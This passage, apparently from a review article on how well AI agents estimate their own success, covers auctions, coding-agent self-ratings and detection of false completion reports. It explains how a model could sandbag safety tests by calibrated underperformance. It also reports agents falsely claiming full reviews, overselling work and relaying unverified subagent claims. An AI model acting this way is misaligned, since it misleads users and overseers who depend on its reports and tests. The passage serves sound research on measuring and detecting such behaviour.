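u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

If the first dollar has a positive value, every other dollar does too. The real evidence is that the models kept to their cut-offs. The answer format may have helped them do so, since each model wrote its percentage and then its decision on the same line.

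A model may have used a cut-off above 50% because it was risk-averse, because the prompt instructed it to decline any contract on which it was not confident, or because it allowed for its own estimates being too high. A higher cut-off would have reduced profit if the estimates had been accurate, but because they were inflated, it brought the decisions closer to what they should have been.

### What the contracts leave out

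Barkan and colleagues switched off private reasoning in both experiments for the models that have it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe weaker versions of these models than people normally use. However, in a third experiment, with longer tasks and reasoning allowed, the reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others. The experiments also had no human comparison, so they don't show whether programmers would also be overconfident about the same contracts.

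The contracts left out the 676 tasks that some of the original models solved and others failed. A model could sort the remaining tasks, which the original models either all solved or all failed, just by knowing what is hard for language models in general. Choosing among the omitted tasks would probably be harder and would be a better test of self-knowledge.

Barkan and colleagues were interested in costly failures partly because of deliberate misbehaviour. A model might deliberately score below its ability on a safety test, which is called sandbagging. To hit a chosen score, it has to predict accurately which questions it would get right. Suppose it aims for 50% and predicts that it can answer 80% of the questions correctly. It might then try on 62.5% of them and fail the rest on purpose. If its real success rate is 60%, it will score 37.5%. The researchers expect current models to undershoot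 by enough for testers to notice, but this protection would disappear if models became well calibrated.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The contractors considered one offer at a time. Someone who picks the best of several options faces another problem, even if the estimates are not too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Its simplest example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors (mean 0, standard deviation 1), then picks the option with the highest estimate.

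The average size of that estimate follows in three steps. First, the difference between two of the estimates has a standard deviation of √2, so its average size, ignoring the sign, is

√2 × √(2/π) = 2/√π ≈ 1.13

Second, for any three numbers, the three differences between pairs add up to twice the distance from the lowest to the highest. That distance is therefore, on average,

3 × 1.13 / 2 ≈ 1.69

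Third, the errors are symmetrical, so the highest estimate lies as far above zero on average as the lowest lies below it:

average of the highest estimate = 1.69 / 2 ≈ 0.85

The analyst picks the option with the highest of three estimates, expects 0.85 and gets 0. Each estimate was unbiased before the choice, but the highest one usually has a positive error. The overestimate grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options.

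If the options differ in true value, the best one depends less on a lucky error to rank first. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the following results for three options. The overestimates originally published were much smaller because of a simulation error. For a gap of 1, for example, the correction raises the overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54.

| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
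|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The choice itself may be sensible. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the mistake is believing the winning estimate.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. When both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

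usual value + [variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)] × (estimate − usual value)

Suppose agents' true chances of success on a certain kind of job average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. Statisticians would then shrink an estimate of 90% toward the average, to 60 + [100 / (100 + 400)] × 30 = 66%. (This ignores that probabilities cannot go above 100%.)

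If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them towards the same value keeps their order, so the operator makes the same choice with more realistic expectations. If some estimates are noisier than others, the choice can change. One reader of Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box was labelled 50 and held exactly 50 coins. The other nine each held 45, but their labels had large random errors, and the highest was 60. For the same reason, an agent with a well-tested estimate of 85% can be a better choice than one with an untested estimate of 95%.

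Other readers objected that the remedy needs a usual value and an error size, which may also be guesses. The objection is weaker for an operator with a log of similar jobs, who can calculate both from past results. For a new kind of task, the operator would have to borrow figures from something similar.

### An auction with one bidder

In an auction for work, agents state their own prices and chances of success, and the operator chooses among them. Auctions are attractive when each agent knows something about its fit for a task that the operator does not. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether language models know enough about themselves for such an auction to work.

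A small example shows how much that knowledge can be worth. A finished job is worth $10. A strong agent costs $3 per attempt and a weak one costs $1. On half of the jobs, both can succeed. On 30% only the strong agent can, on 10% only the weak one can, and on 10% neither can. Always using the strong agent earns 0.8 × 10 − 3 = $5 per job on average, always using the weak one earns 0.6 × 10 − 1 = $5, and running both earns 0.9 × 10 − 4 = $5. If each agent knows which jobs it can do and bids only for those, the operator can take the cheapest bid:

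0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = $7.50

If both agents claim they can do every job, the weak one always wins because it is cheaper, and the average falls back to $5.

Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Before working on a task, each of six models estimated its chance of fixing the fault in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need. The researchers took the actual results from separate runs. They also calculated the models' bids themselves, from a formula for the lowest payment at which the agent would expect to break even:

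bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the stated chance of success, and $2 is the penalty for a failure. For each task, a computer then drew 100 random prices between $0 and $1. The model won the job whenever its bid was below the price, and it earned that price if it succeeded.

*Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, by Krishnan and Fradkin, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 84.6% of its auctions because it was the most overconfident model, not because it was the most capable. In each simulated auction, a single model bid against a random price, so Gemini did not compete directly with the other five models.

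| | Average stated chance | Success rate | Brier skill | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +0.060 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +0.018 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 | 21.6% |

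The bid formula explains most of Gemini's 84.6% win rate. Ignoring token costs, Gemini would bid 2 × 0.071 / 0.929 = $0.15 at a stated 92.9% chance of success, which is below a random price 85% of the time. If Gemini had always stated its actual success rate of 80.6%, it would have bid $0.48 and won about 52% of the auctions. Any stated chance below two thirds gives a bid above $1, which can never win. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks as Gemini but lost nearly every auction because it underestimated its chance of success.

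Gemini's token estimates were even further off than its success estimates. It expected to use 1,801 tokens but used 55,969. This error affected its bids less because the $2 penalty was so large.

The Brier skill in the table is positive if a model's Brier score is better than that of a constant forecast. Only the two Claude models had positive skill, and only slightly. The GPT models' underconfidence may also be partly due to the prompt, which described the task but not the tools the agent would have. The success rates came from a strong setup with a command line and test results. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 (74%) in that setup but only 24 (48%) in a more limited one without them, so an estimate of about 63% would be too low for the first setup and too high for the second.

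Gemini also had the highest reported profit, at $0.303 per auction, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty for a failed job. If correct, it would suggest that overconfidence is profitable. Gemini could succeed on only 80.6% of the tasks, and the random prices averaged $0.50, so its income could not have been more than about $0.40 per auction. That leaves at most $0.10 for penalties, or one failed job in every 20 auctions. Because Gemini won 84.6% of the auctions, it could have failed so rarely only by avoiding most of the tasks beyond its ability, and its negative Brier skill is strong evidence against that. If its wins had been unrelated to its ability on each task, it would have earned about $0.39 per auction and paid about $0.33 in penalties, for a profit of about $0.06. The reported profits may therefore leave out some of the losses from failed work.

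### Lucky errors and lasting overconfidence

The optimizer's curse and habitual overconfidence both make winning estimates too high. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of success on every job, and their estimates vary randomly around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The operator gives each job to the agent with the highest estimate. Each agent wins a third of the jobs, and the winning estimate is on average 8.5 points too high. If one agent adds 20 points to all its estimates, it wins about 87% of the jobs, and the winning estimate is on average about 21 points too high.

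An operator can tell the two situations apart by asking the winner for a new estimate. In the first, the error that won the agent the job is unlikely to recur, so the new estimate will average 60%. In the second, the overconfident agent will still say about 80%. Averaging several estimates from each agent therefore helps against random errors but not against lasting overconfidence. An operator can detect lasting overconfidence from a record of results, because an agent that states 80% on job after job but succeeds on 60% of them is overrating itself.

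Gemini's results mostly show persistent overconfidence, since its average estimate across the 93 tasks was 12 points too high. It had no rivals in the auction, so it could not have won by happening to overestimate the most of the six models. Chance errors still had some effect on which tasks a model won, because it won more often where its estimate was highest, and those tasks included ones it had overrated by chance.

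In the example with three agents, the operator's success rate doesn't suffer, because all three are equally good. It would fall if the overconfident agent took work from a better one. Fradkin and Krishnan's six models had similar success rates overall but did not always solve the same tasks. On the 50 tasks that all six had attempted, GPT-5.2 solved the most, with 37, while choosing the right model for each task could have raised the total to 42. Perfect bids could therefore have added at most five tasks.

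### Six models competing for work

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models compete for those 50 tasks. They used the more limited setup, in which an agent had to write its patch without running any tests. Each model stated an asking price and its chance of success p, and the job went to the model with the highest score:

score = p × (value of the job − asking price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

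If the first model failed, a different one got a second attempt. The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks, compared with 24 when GPT-5.2 made both attempts at every task. This gain may come entirely from having several models to choose from, rather than from the bids. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks and assign them to the same six models. With these assignments, the models solved 27 tasks, while a second run of the market solved only 23. The researchers attribute most of the market's drop to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won many jobs and did poorly on them.

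The evidence that the bids made things worse is weak. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, more than the four-task difference between the second run and the central assignment. The experiment does suggest that the bids contained little useful information. A market with informed bidders should have beaten a single model choosing from descriptions, and there was no sign that this one did.

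### Track records and liability

The simplest remedy Fradkin and Krishnan tried was to give each model a short summary of its past performance before it estimated its chance of solving a task. The summary covered the model's results on the other tasks, its average stated confidence and how far it had underestimated its token use. Where possible, it also covered earlier tasks from the same software project. The summary for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, showed that it had solved 81.5% of 92 other tasks after predicting 76.6%, and 85.7% of those from one mathematics library after predicting 68.0%.

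Averaged over the six models, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.062, and the stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. Seeing a summary of their own results therefore improved the models' estimates, as expected if those estimates otherwise rest on text about other people's work. But Brier skill rose only from −0.107 to −0.022, so the models still did no better than a constant forecast. Gemini won fewer of the simulated auctions and the OpenAI models won more, while average profit hardly changed. The summary covered the models' general ability, but to bid well they needed to know which tasks they could do.

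In the competitive market, the researchers used a stricter version of the rule. Each model had to start its estimate from its past success rate minus any past overconfidence, and could go higher only if the task looked easier than average. A model with Gemini's record would start at 80.6 − 12.3 = 68.3%. This is below its actual success rate, so the rule penalises overconfidence as well as correcting it. The market then solved 28 tasks, five more than in the second run, but this difference is again within the variation between runs.

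An operator can also apply the correction without relying on the model. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest weighting each bid by a quality score, which could combine the accuracy of the agent's past estimates, its performance on similar tasks, and how often an independent checker accepted its work. One reader of Krishnan's post pointed out that developers change their models often, so a record would have to be specific to one version and would soon go out of date. The reader added that the tools and context around a model also affect its performance. GPT-5.2, for example, dropped from 37 tasks to 24 in a weaker setup.

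Liability gives an agent, or its owner, a reason to bid accurately. In the auction against random prices, an agent that paid for its own failures would do best by stating its true chance of success. If that chance were 80%, its break-even bid would be $0.50, ignoring token costs. If it claimed 93% instead, it would also win the jobs priced between $0.15 and $0.50 and lose money on them. At a price of $0.30, it would make 0.8 × $0.30 − 0.2 × $2.00 = −$0.16 on average.

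In the competitive market, the penalty for failure was a fixed fraction of the job's value multiplied by (0.5 + p), where p was the agent's stated chance of success. An agent that claimed 90% and failed would therefore pay more than one that had claimed 60%. However, the operator also used p to work out how likely the penalty was, so the expected penalty in the score was proportional to (1 − p) × (0.5 + p), which is 0.44 for a claim of 60% but only 0.14 for a claim of 90%. Exaggeration therefore improved an agent's chance of winning, and the higher penalty applied only if the agent failed.

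A penalty also has to fall on someone who can respond to it. The models in this market did not keep their earnings, and the operator paid for all their runs. Fradkin and Krishnan imagine later markets in which outside owners enter their own agents and pay the token costs. An owner who lost money on an overconfident agent could recalibrate its bids or withdraw it, even if the model's stated confidence stayed at 93%.

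## Coding agents' ratings of unfinished and finished work

An agent bidding for a job can base its estimate only on the description. Once it has started work, it can also inspect the code. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether this extra evidence improves estimates. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software that average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

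As in the login-service example, separate agents running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it and after it. Two reviewers rated the finished patch, and one of them looked for bugs first. All of these agents could search and read files but could not run tests.

| Average estimate | Success rate | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Finished patch, bug-finding |
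|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

A calibrated agent's average estimate would match the success rate in every column. New evidence would raise its estimates for some tasks and lower them for others, but the changes should roughly cancel out over the same 100 tasks. Claude's average fell from 64% to 17%, and was 61% for the finished patches. The tasks and their outcomes were the same throughout, so much of that movement must come from the kind of material the agent was reading or the question it had to answer.

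The agents were also more likely to overrate failed tasks than to underrate successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. Both before and after the work, every model's Brier score was worse than that of a constant forecast equal to the model's success rate. Claude's bug-finding reviewer came closest, scoring 0.26 against 0.20 for the constant forecast.

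### Better ranking with less information

The agents that had seen no patch were slightly better at telling successes from failures than the ordinary reviewers, as measured by AUROC.

| AUROC | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Finished patch, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
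| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch draws the reviewer's attention to whether the code looks plausible, and code from capable models nearly always does. An agent without a patch has to think about what makes the task hard. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that had seen no patch put the chance of success at 45%. It said the main risk was that the repairing agent would need the exact name of an internal browser setting and had no reference to look it up in. The reviewer read a tidy implementation, found the logic sound and put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

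The evidence for this pattern is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals run from 0.49 to 0.78 and from 0.42 to 0.67. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so a few tasks can change the result substantially. The AUROC is lower after the work for all three models, but chance alone would produce that one time in eight if the results were independent, and these models faced the same tasks. Gemini adds almost no evidence because its estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left hardly any room to rank the tasks.

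Claude's bug-finding reviewer read the same patches as the ordinary reviewer, and it ranked them as accurately as the agent that had seen none. If the patches themselves were misleading, they should have misled both reviewers. The wording of the question may therefore matter more than the amount of information, although GPT-5.2-Codex showed no such recovery.

### Doubt that does not predict failure

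Confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. But the drop did not predict failure. At every checkpoint, average confidence in successful and failed runs differed by no more than five points. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Stopping every Claude run rated below 20% at the three-quarter mark would probably end most of Claude's runs, including many that would have succeeded.

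The prompt may have caused part of the fall in confidence. It asked the agent to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. The record of an unfinished run usually contains such signs, such as wrong turns and failed commands, and it lacks a complete solution. A finished patch doesn't include the wrong turns, which could explain why confidence was so much higher at the end.

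### Reviewers told to look for bugs

The bug-finding prompt succeeded most clearly on a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The task was to fix how the catalogue's search handled a book's identifier in Project Runeberg, another online library. The patch added one line to put the identifier on the list of fields the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched the treatment of other identifiers and gave the patch 85%.

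The bug-finding reviewer followed the data one step further and found that the function that builds the response omitted the new field, so users would never see the identifier even if the search engine returned it. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed. Both reviewers could open the same files, but only the bug-finding reviewer's instructions made it look past the changed line. The same instructions did not prevent overconfidence in the login-service example, where a reviewer gave a failing patch 85%.

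On average, the prompt lowered estimates by 12 to 15 points. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

Those gains could arise without better reviewing. When at least two thirds of the patches fail, a reviewer that subtracts 12 points from every estimate becomes better calibrated but no better at telling which patches work. A reviewer that finds real bugs should lower its estimates mainly for the patches that fail. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates dropped for successful and failed patches.

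| | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only lowered the reviewer's estimates. Recalibrating the ordinary reviews with Platt scaling did far better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30, and needed no second review. The 0.01 is probably too low, though. On 100 new tasks, the success rate would differ from its expected value by about four points through chance alone, so such a small error suggests that the correction was fitted and tested on the same tasks. Recalibration also doesn't improve the reviewer's weak ranking of patches. With an AUROC of 0.58, most corrected estimates would lie near 35%, and an operator who accepts only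 patches rated above 50% would accept very few.

Gemini's and Claude's ratings fell more for failures than for successes, which suggests that these reviewers found real faults. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so a larger sample could show that their ratings, too, fell about equally for both.

Taking the lower of the estimates from before and after the work brought GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates closer to its success rate, cutting its ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. It didn't make them better at ranking successes above failures, and AUROC stayed at 0.57. Taking the higher estimate gave the best AUROC in the study (0.68) but a worse ECE (0.44). With so few successes, the differences in AUROC may be due to chance.

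Asking all three models is not much of a safeguard either. Before the work began, their predictions of success or failure agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. The reviews raised the number of tasks with a correct shared prediction from about 11 to 17, but their main benefit was that the models agreed on a wrong prediction much less often.

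### Confidence that rises during the work

Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they had agents rate their own runs. They tested ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier and generally easier set of software repairs. Some models appeared twice, such as GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call, it estimated its chance of fixing the issue with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

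All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Runs that ended early do not explain the rise in overconfidence, because the researchers carried each run's last estimate forward, so the average at every step covered the same tasks. The average of calibrated estimates would have stayed level here too.

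The Sonnet models' estimates were most informative early on. Their confidence rose faster in runs that would succeed than in runs that would fail, so the gap in confidence widened at first and AUROC rose. Later, confidence in the failing runs caught up, and AUROC fell below its value at the first step. AUROC partly recovered for several Sonnet models when they reflected on the submitted work.

The final estimate was significantly better at ranking runs than the first for only four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning). The reasoning models sometimes did worse than the others, although the researchers had expected reasoning to help.

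Several differences between the experiments could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and newer models, and asked an outside agent to look for signs of confusion. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that accurate estimates mattered more than success, and that 70 calls were more than it strictly needed. Their agent's earlier estimates stayed in its conversation, where they could influence later ones. It could also run code, so it often had a passing test to cite.

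### An agent's own run and a fresh reviewer

An agent that rates its own run can see its whole history, including the tests it ran and the reasons it gave for each choice. A separate reviewer on the same model starts without that history and hasn't committed to the solution. But it shares the model's gaps in knowledge, so it may miss a fault for the same reason the first agent introduced it.

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether reviewers favour patches by their own model, using 25 tasks and two of the models.

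| Average rating | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex as reviewer | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini as reviewer | 91% | 72% |

GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, which looks like favouritism until one reads the second row. Gemini also preferred GPT-5.2-Codex's patches, by 19 points. If d is the extra credit that both reviewers give to GPT-5.2-Codex's patches and s is the bonus that each gives to its own, then

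d + s = 23 and d − s = 19

which gives d = 21 and s = 2. The reviewers agreed about whose patches were better, and the bonus for their own was about two points. Since both also overrated the other model's patches, self-preference cannot explain the overconfidence.

In that test, though, no reviewer had written the patch earlier in its own conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares how a model judges an action from its own previous turn with how it judges the same action when a user presents it in a new conversation. It finds that models judge the action more leniently when it comes from their own previous turn. One of its settings uses software issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches were likely, and compares the ratings with the results of the official tests. A model may therefore be lenient towards work that appears as its own even if it does not favour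 patches in its own style. This is a reason to review work in a new conversation, but the reviewers in the first study were not well calibrated even then.

The tests an agent writes for its own code are weaker evidence that the code works than they seem. *FeatureArc* (2026) gives agents software features to develop over several stages and checks each stage with hidden tests. When an agent's own final test passed, the stage passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. In a matched comparison of stages from the same task, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

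Self-tests were least reliable after a stage had gone wrong. Of 713 such stages that still ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests. Agents failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Even self-tests that targeted every listed criterion missed some of the specification's requirements. An agent that misreads a requirement is likely to make the same mistake in both the code and the test, so the test will pass.

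### Scores for finished programs

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, whose AgentTime work measured forecasts of duration, also asked agents to score the programs they had rebuilt in ProgramBench from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each score with the share of hidden tests that the program passed. Here the agents rated the quality of their work, whereas in the coding studies above they estimated the chance that a patch was entirely correct.

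Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored their own programs about 20 points too high on average. Their scores had little relation to how well they had done on each program, and both models gave themselves high scores even for failures. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes with a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86 for programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

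The question changed between the two rounds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score before they stopped, "estimated from your own sense of effort", which a model could take as a question about how hard it had tried. Sol and Opus 5 got a separate message afterwards asking how well they had done, and a follow-up question can suggest that something is wrong. The new wording did not stop Sol from overrating itself, but we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the model without running Opus 4.8 on the new question or Opus 5 on the old one.

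Opus 5's high test scores may also explain why it underrated itself. It passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so it could not have overrated itself by more than about three points overall, and any hedging would count as underrating. A model that answered 86 every time would look modest on these tasks. On the one program that went badly, the source code of the PHP language, both models noticed a problem but rated themselves about 70, when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%. Moore and Healy's account of cautious estimates predicts this pattern of underrating good work and overrating bad work, so Opus 5's low self-ratings are only weak evidence of better self-knowledge.

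### False reports of completion

Most agents end a task with a written report rather than a score, and developers now test whether these reports are true. A system card is the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

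Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The card's summary gives no figure. It also reports that Opus 5 made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. An unsure answer given with confidence differs from a false report of finished work, but either would mislead a user who relies on the model's tone.

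Smyth and colleagues give rates by model for their file-review tasks. Out of 100 runs per model, the table covers those in which the agent left at least one file unread. The counts are generous to the agents, because a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as read.

| | Runs with unread files | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
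| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |

Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention in its report that its review was incomplete, so counting only explicit false claims would make it look the most honest by far. Opus 5 always either admitted that its review was incomplete or falsely claimed a full one. More capable models within a family were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

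Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than the 58.2% missed by agents that falsely claimed a full review and the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. But users can see from the admission where more checking is needed.

In another experiment, the researchers required six of the models to pass parts of the work to subagents, which report back to the main agent. The agents then covered more files, but they still did not disclose that the work was unfinished in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model. The main agent may be repeating a subagent's false claim in these cases. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". All of these rates come from five demanding scenarios, which the researchers designed partly because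 simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against those models.

Real sessions give a better idea of how common false reports are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts "overselling" in such sessions, where an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better verified than the record supports. The paper warns against using its results to compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

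In the real sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, false claims often appeared beside genuine work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the proposed change the user was waiting for was not updated. Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Both agents had real evidence of success, but it was about something slightly different from what they claimed.

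After a user challenged a false claim, resolving it typically took three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of the agent's working time. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads a report together with the record of the work, picks out each claim it can check, and looks for the kinds of error that agents had admitted to in other sessions. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

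| | Share of unfaithful claims found | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

FaithDetector found more false claims and raised fewer false alarms, so it was better at telling true claims from false ones rather than just flagging more claims. The bug-finding prompt did not achieve this for GPT-5.2-Codex. Part of the gain may come from the format, since FaithDetector had to give a verdict on each claim and the simple question did not require one. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a report that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

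## Search, tools and the decision to ask for help

A coding agent can run its program and see whether it crashes, but an agent that looks up a fact gets back pages about the topic whether or not they contain the answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compares how these two kinds of tool affect an agent's stated confidence. It classes web search, which brings in outside information, as an evidence tool, and a code interpreter, which runs code the model writes, as a verification tool.

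The pilot study tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three conditions: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs more than others). The tool was a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for factual questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and a code interpreter for mathematics problems from MATH-500 and AIME, an American competition.

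The table gives results in the order "no tool → tool with instructions → tool after training".

| | Accuracy | Average confidence on questions that all three got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (search) | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 87.9% → 90.1% → 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 85.9% → 91.1% → 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 96.8% → 91.5% → 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% | 96.8% → 90.4% → 87.9% |
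| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 97.1% → 91.3% → 89.0% |

On the questions in the last column, search raised the model's confidence but produced no additional correct answers, while the code interpreter lowered its confidence.

Search did not necessarily make the model worse calibrated overall. If, without tools, the model was about as confident in all its answers as in these wrong ones, its overconfidence on NQ would have been about 72 points without search, compared with about 53 for the trained search agent, because accuracy rose far more than confidence. On HotpotQA, overconfidence would have risen from about 67 points to 70. The code interpreter did not always help either. With instructions alone, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 15 points, while its confidence on the shared errors fell by only 6.

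Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The agent may treat any results as support for its answer, especially when a passage repeats words from the question. The act of searching may also raise its confidence, whatever it finds.

The pilot can't test this explanation directly, because the tool and the subject changed together. Factual questions came with search and mathematics came with code, and the two trained agents were trained with different methods. A program can also run without errors and compute the wrong thing. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested could run code but still grew more overconfident as they worked.

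Evidence from larger models is hard to interpret. The current version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports August 2026 tests of four commercial models on 783 factual questions, with and without web search. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale attributes the increase to inflated confidence, but overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE of 0.17 at that accuracy. A model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, even if it always states 100%. Either GPT-5 was also underconfident about many correct answers or the figures contain an error.

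### Rewarding a search agent for accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search, answer and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The usual reward for such agents depends only on the answer. The researchers added a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = C − λ(q − C)²

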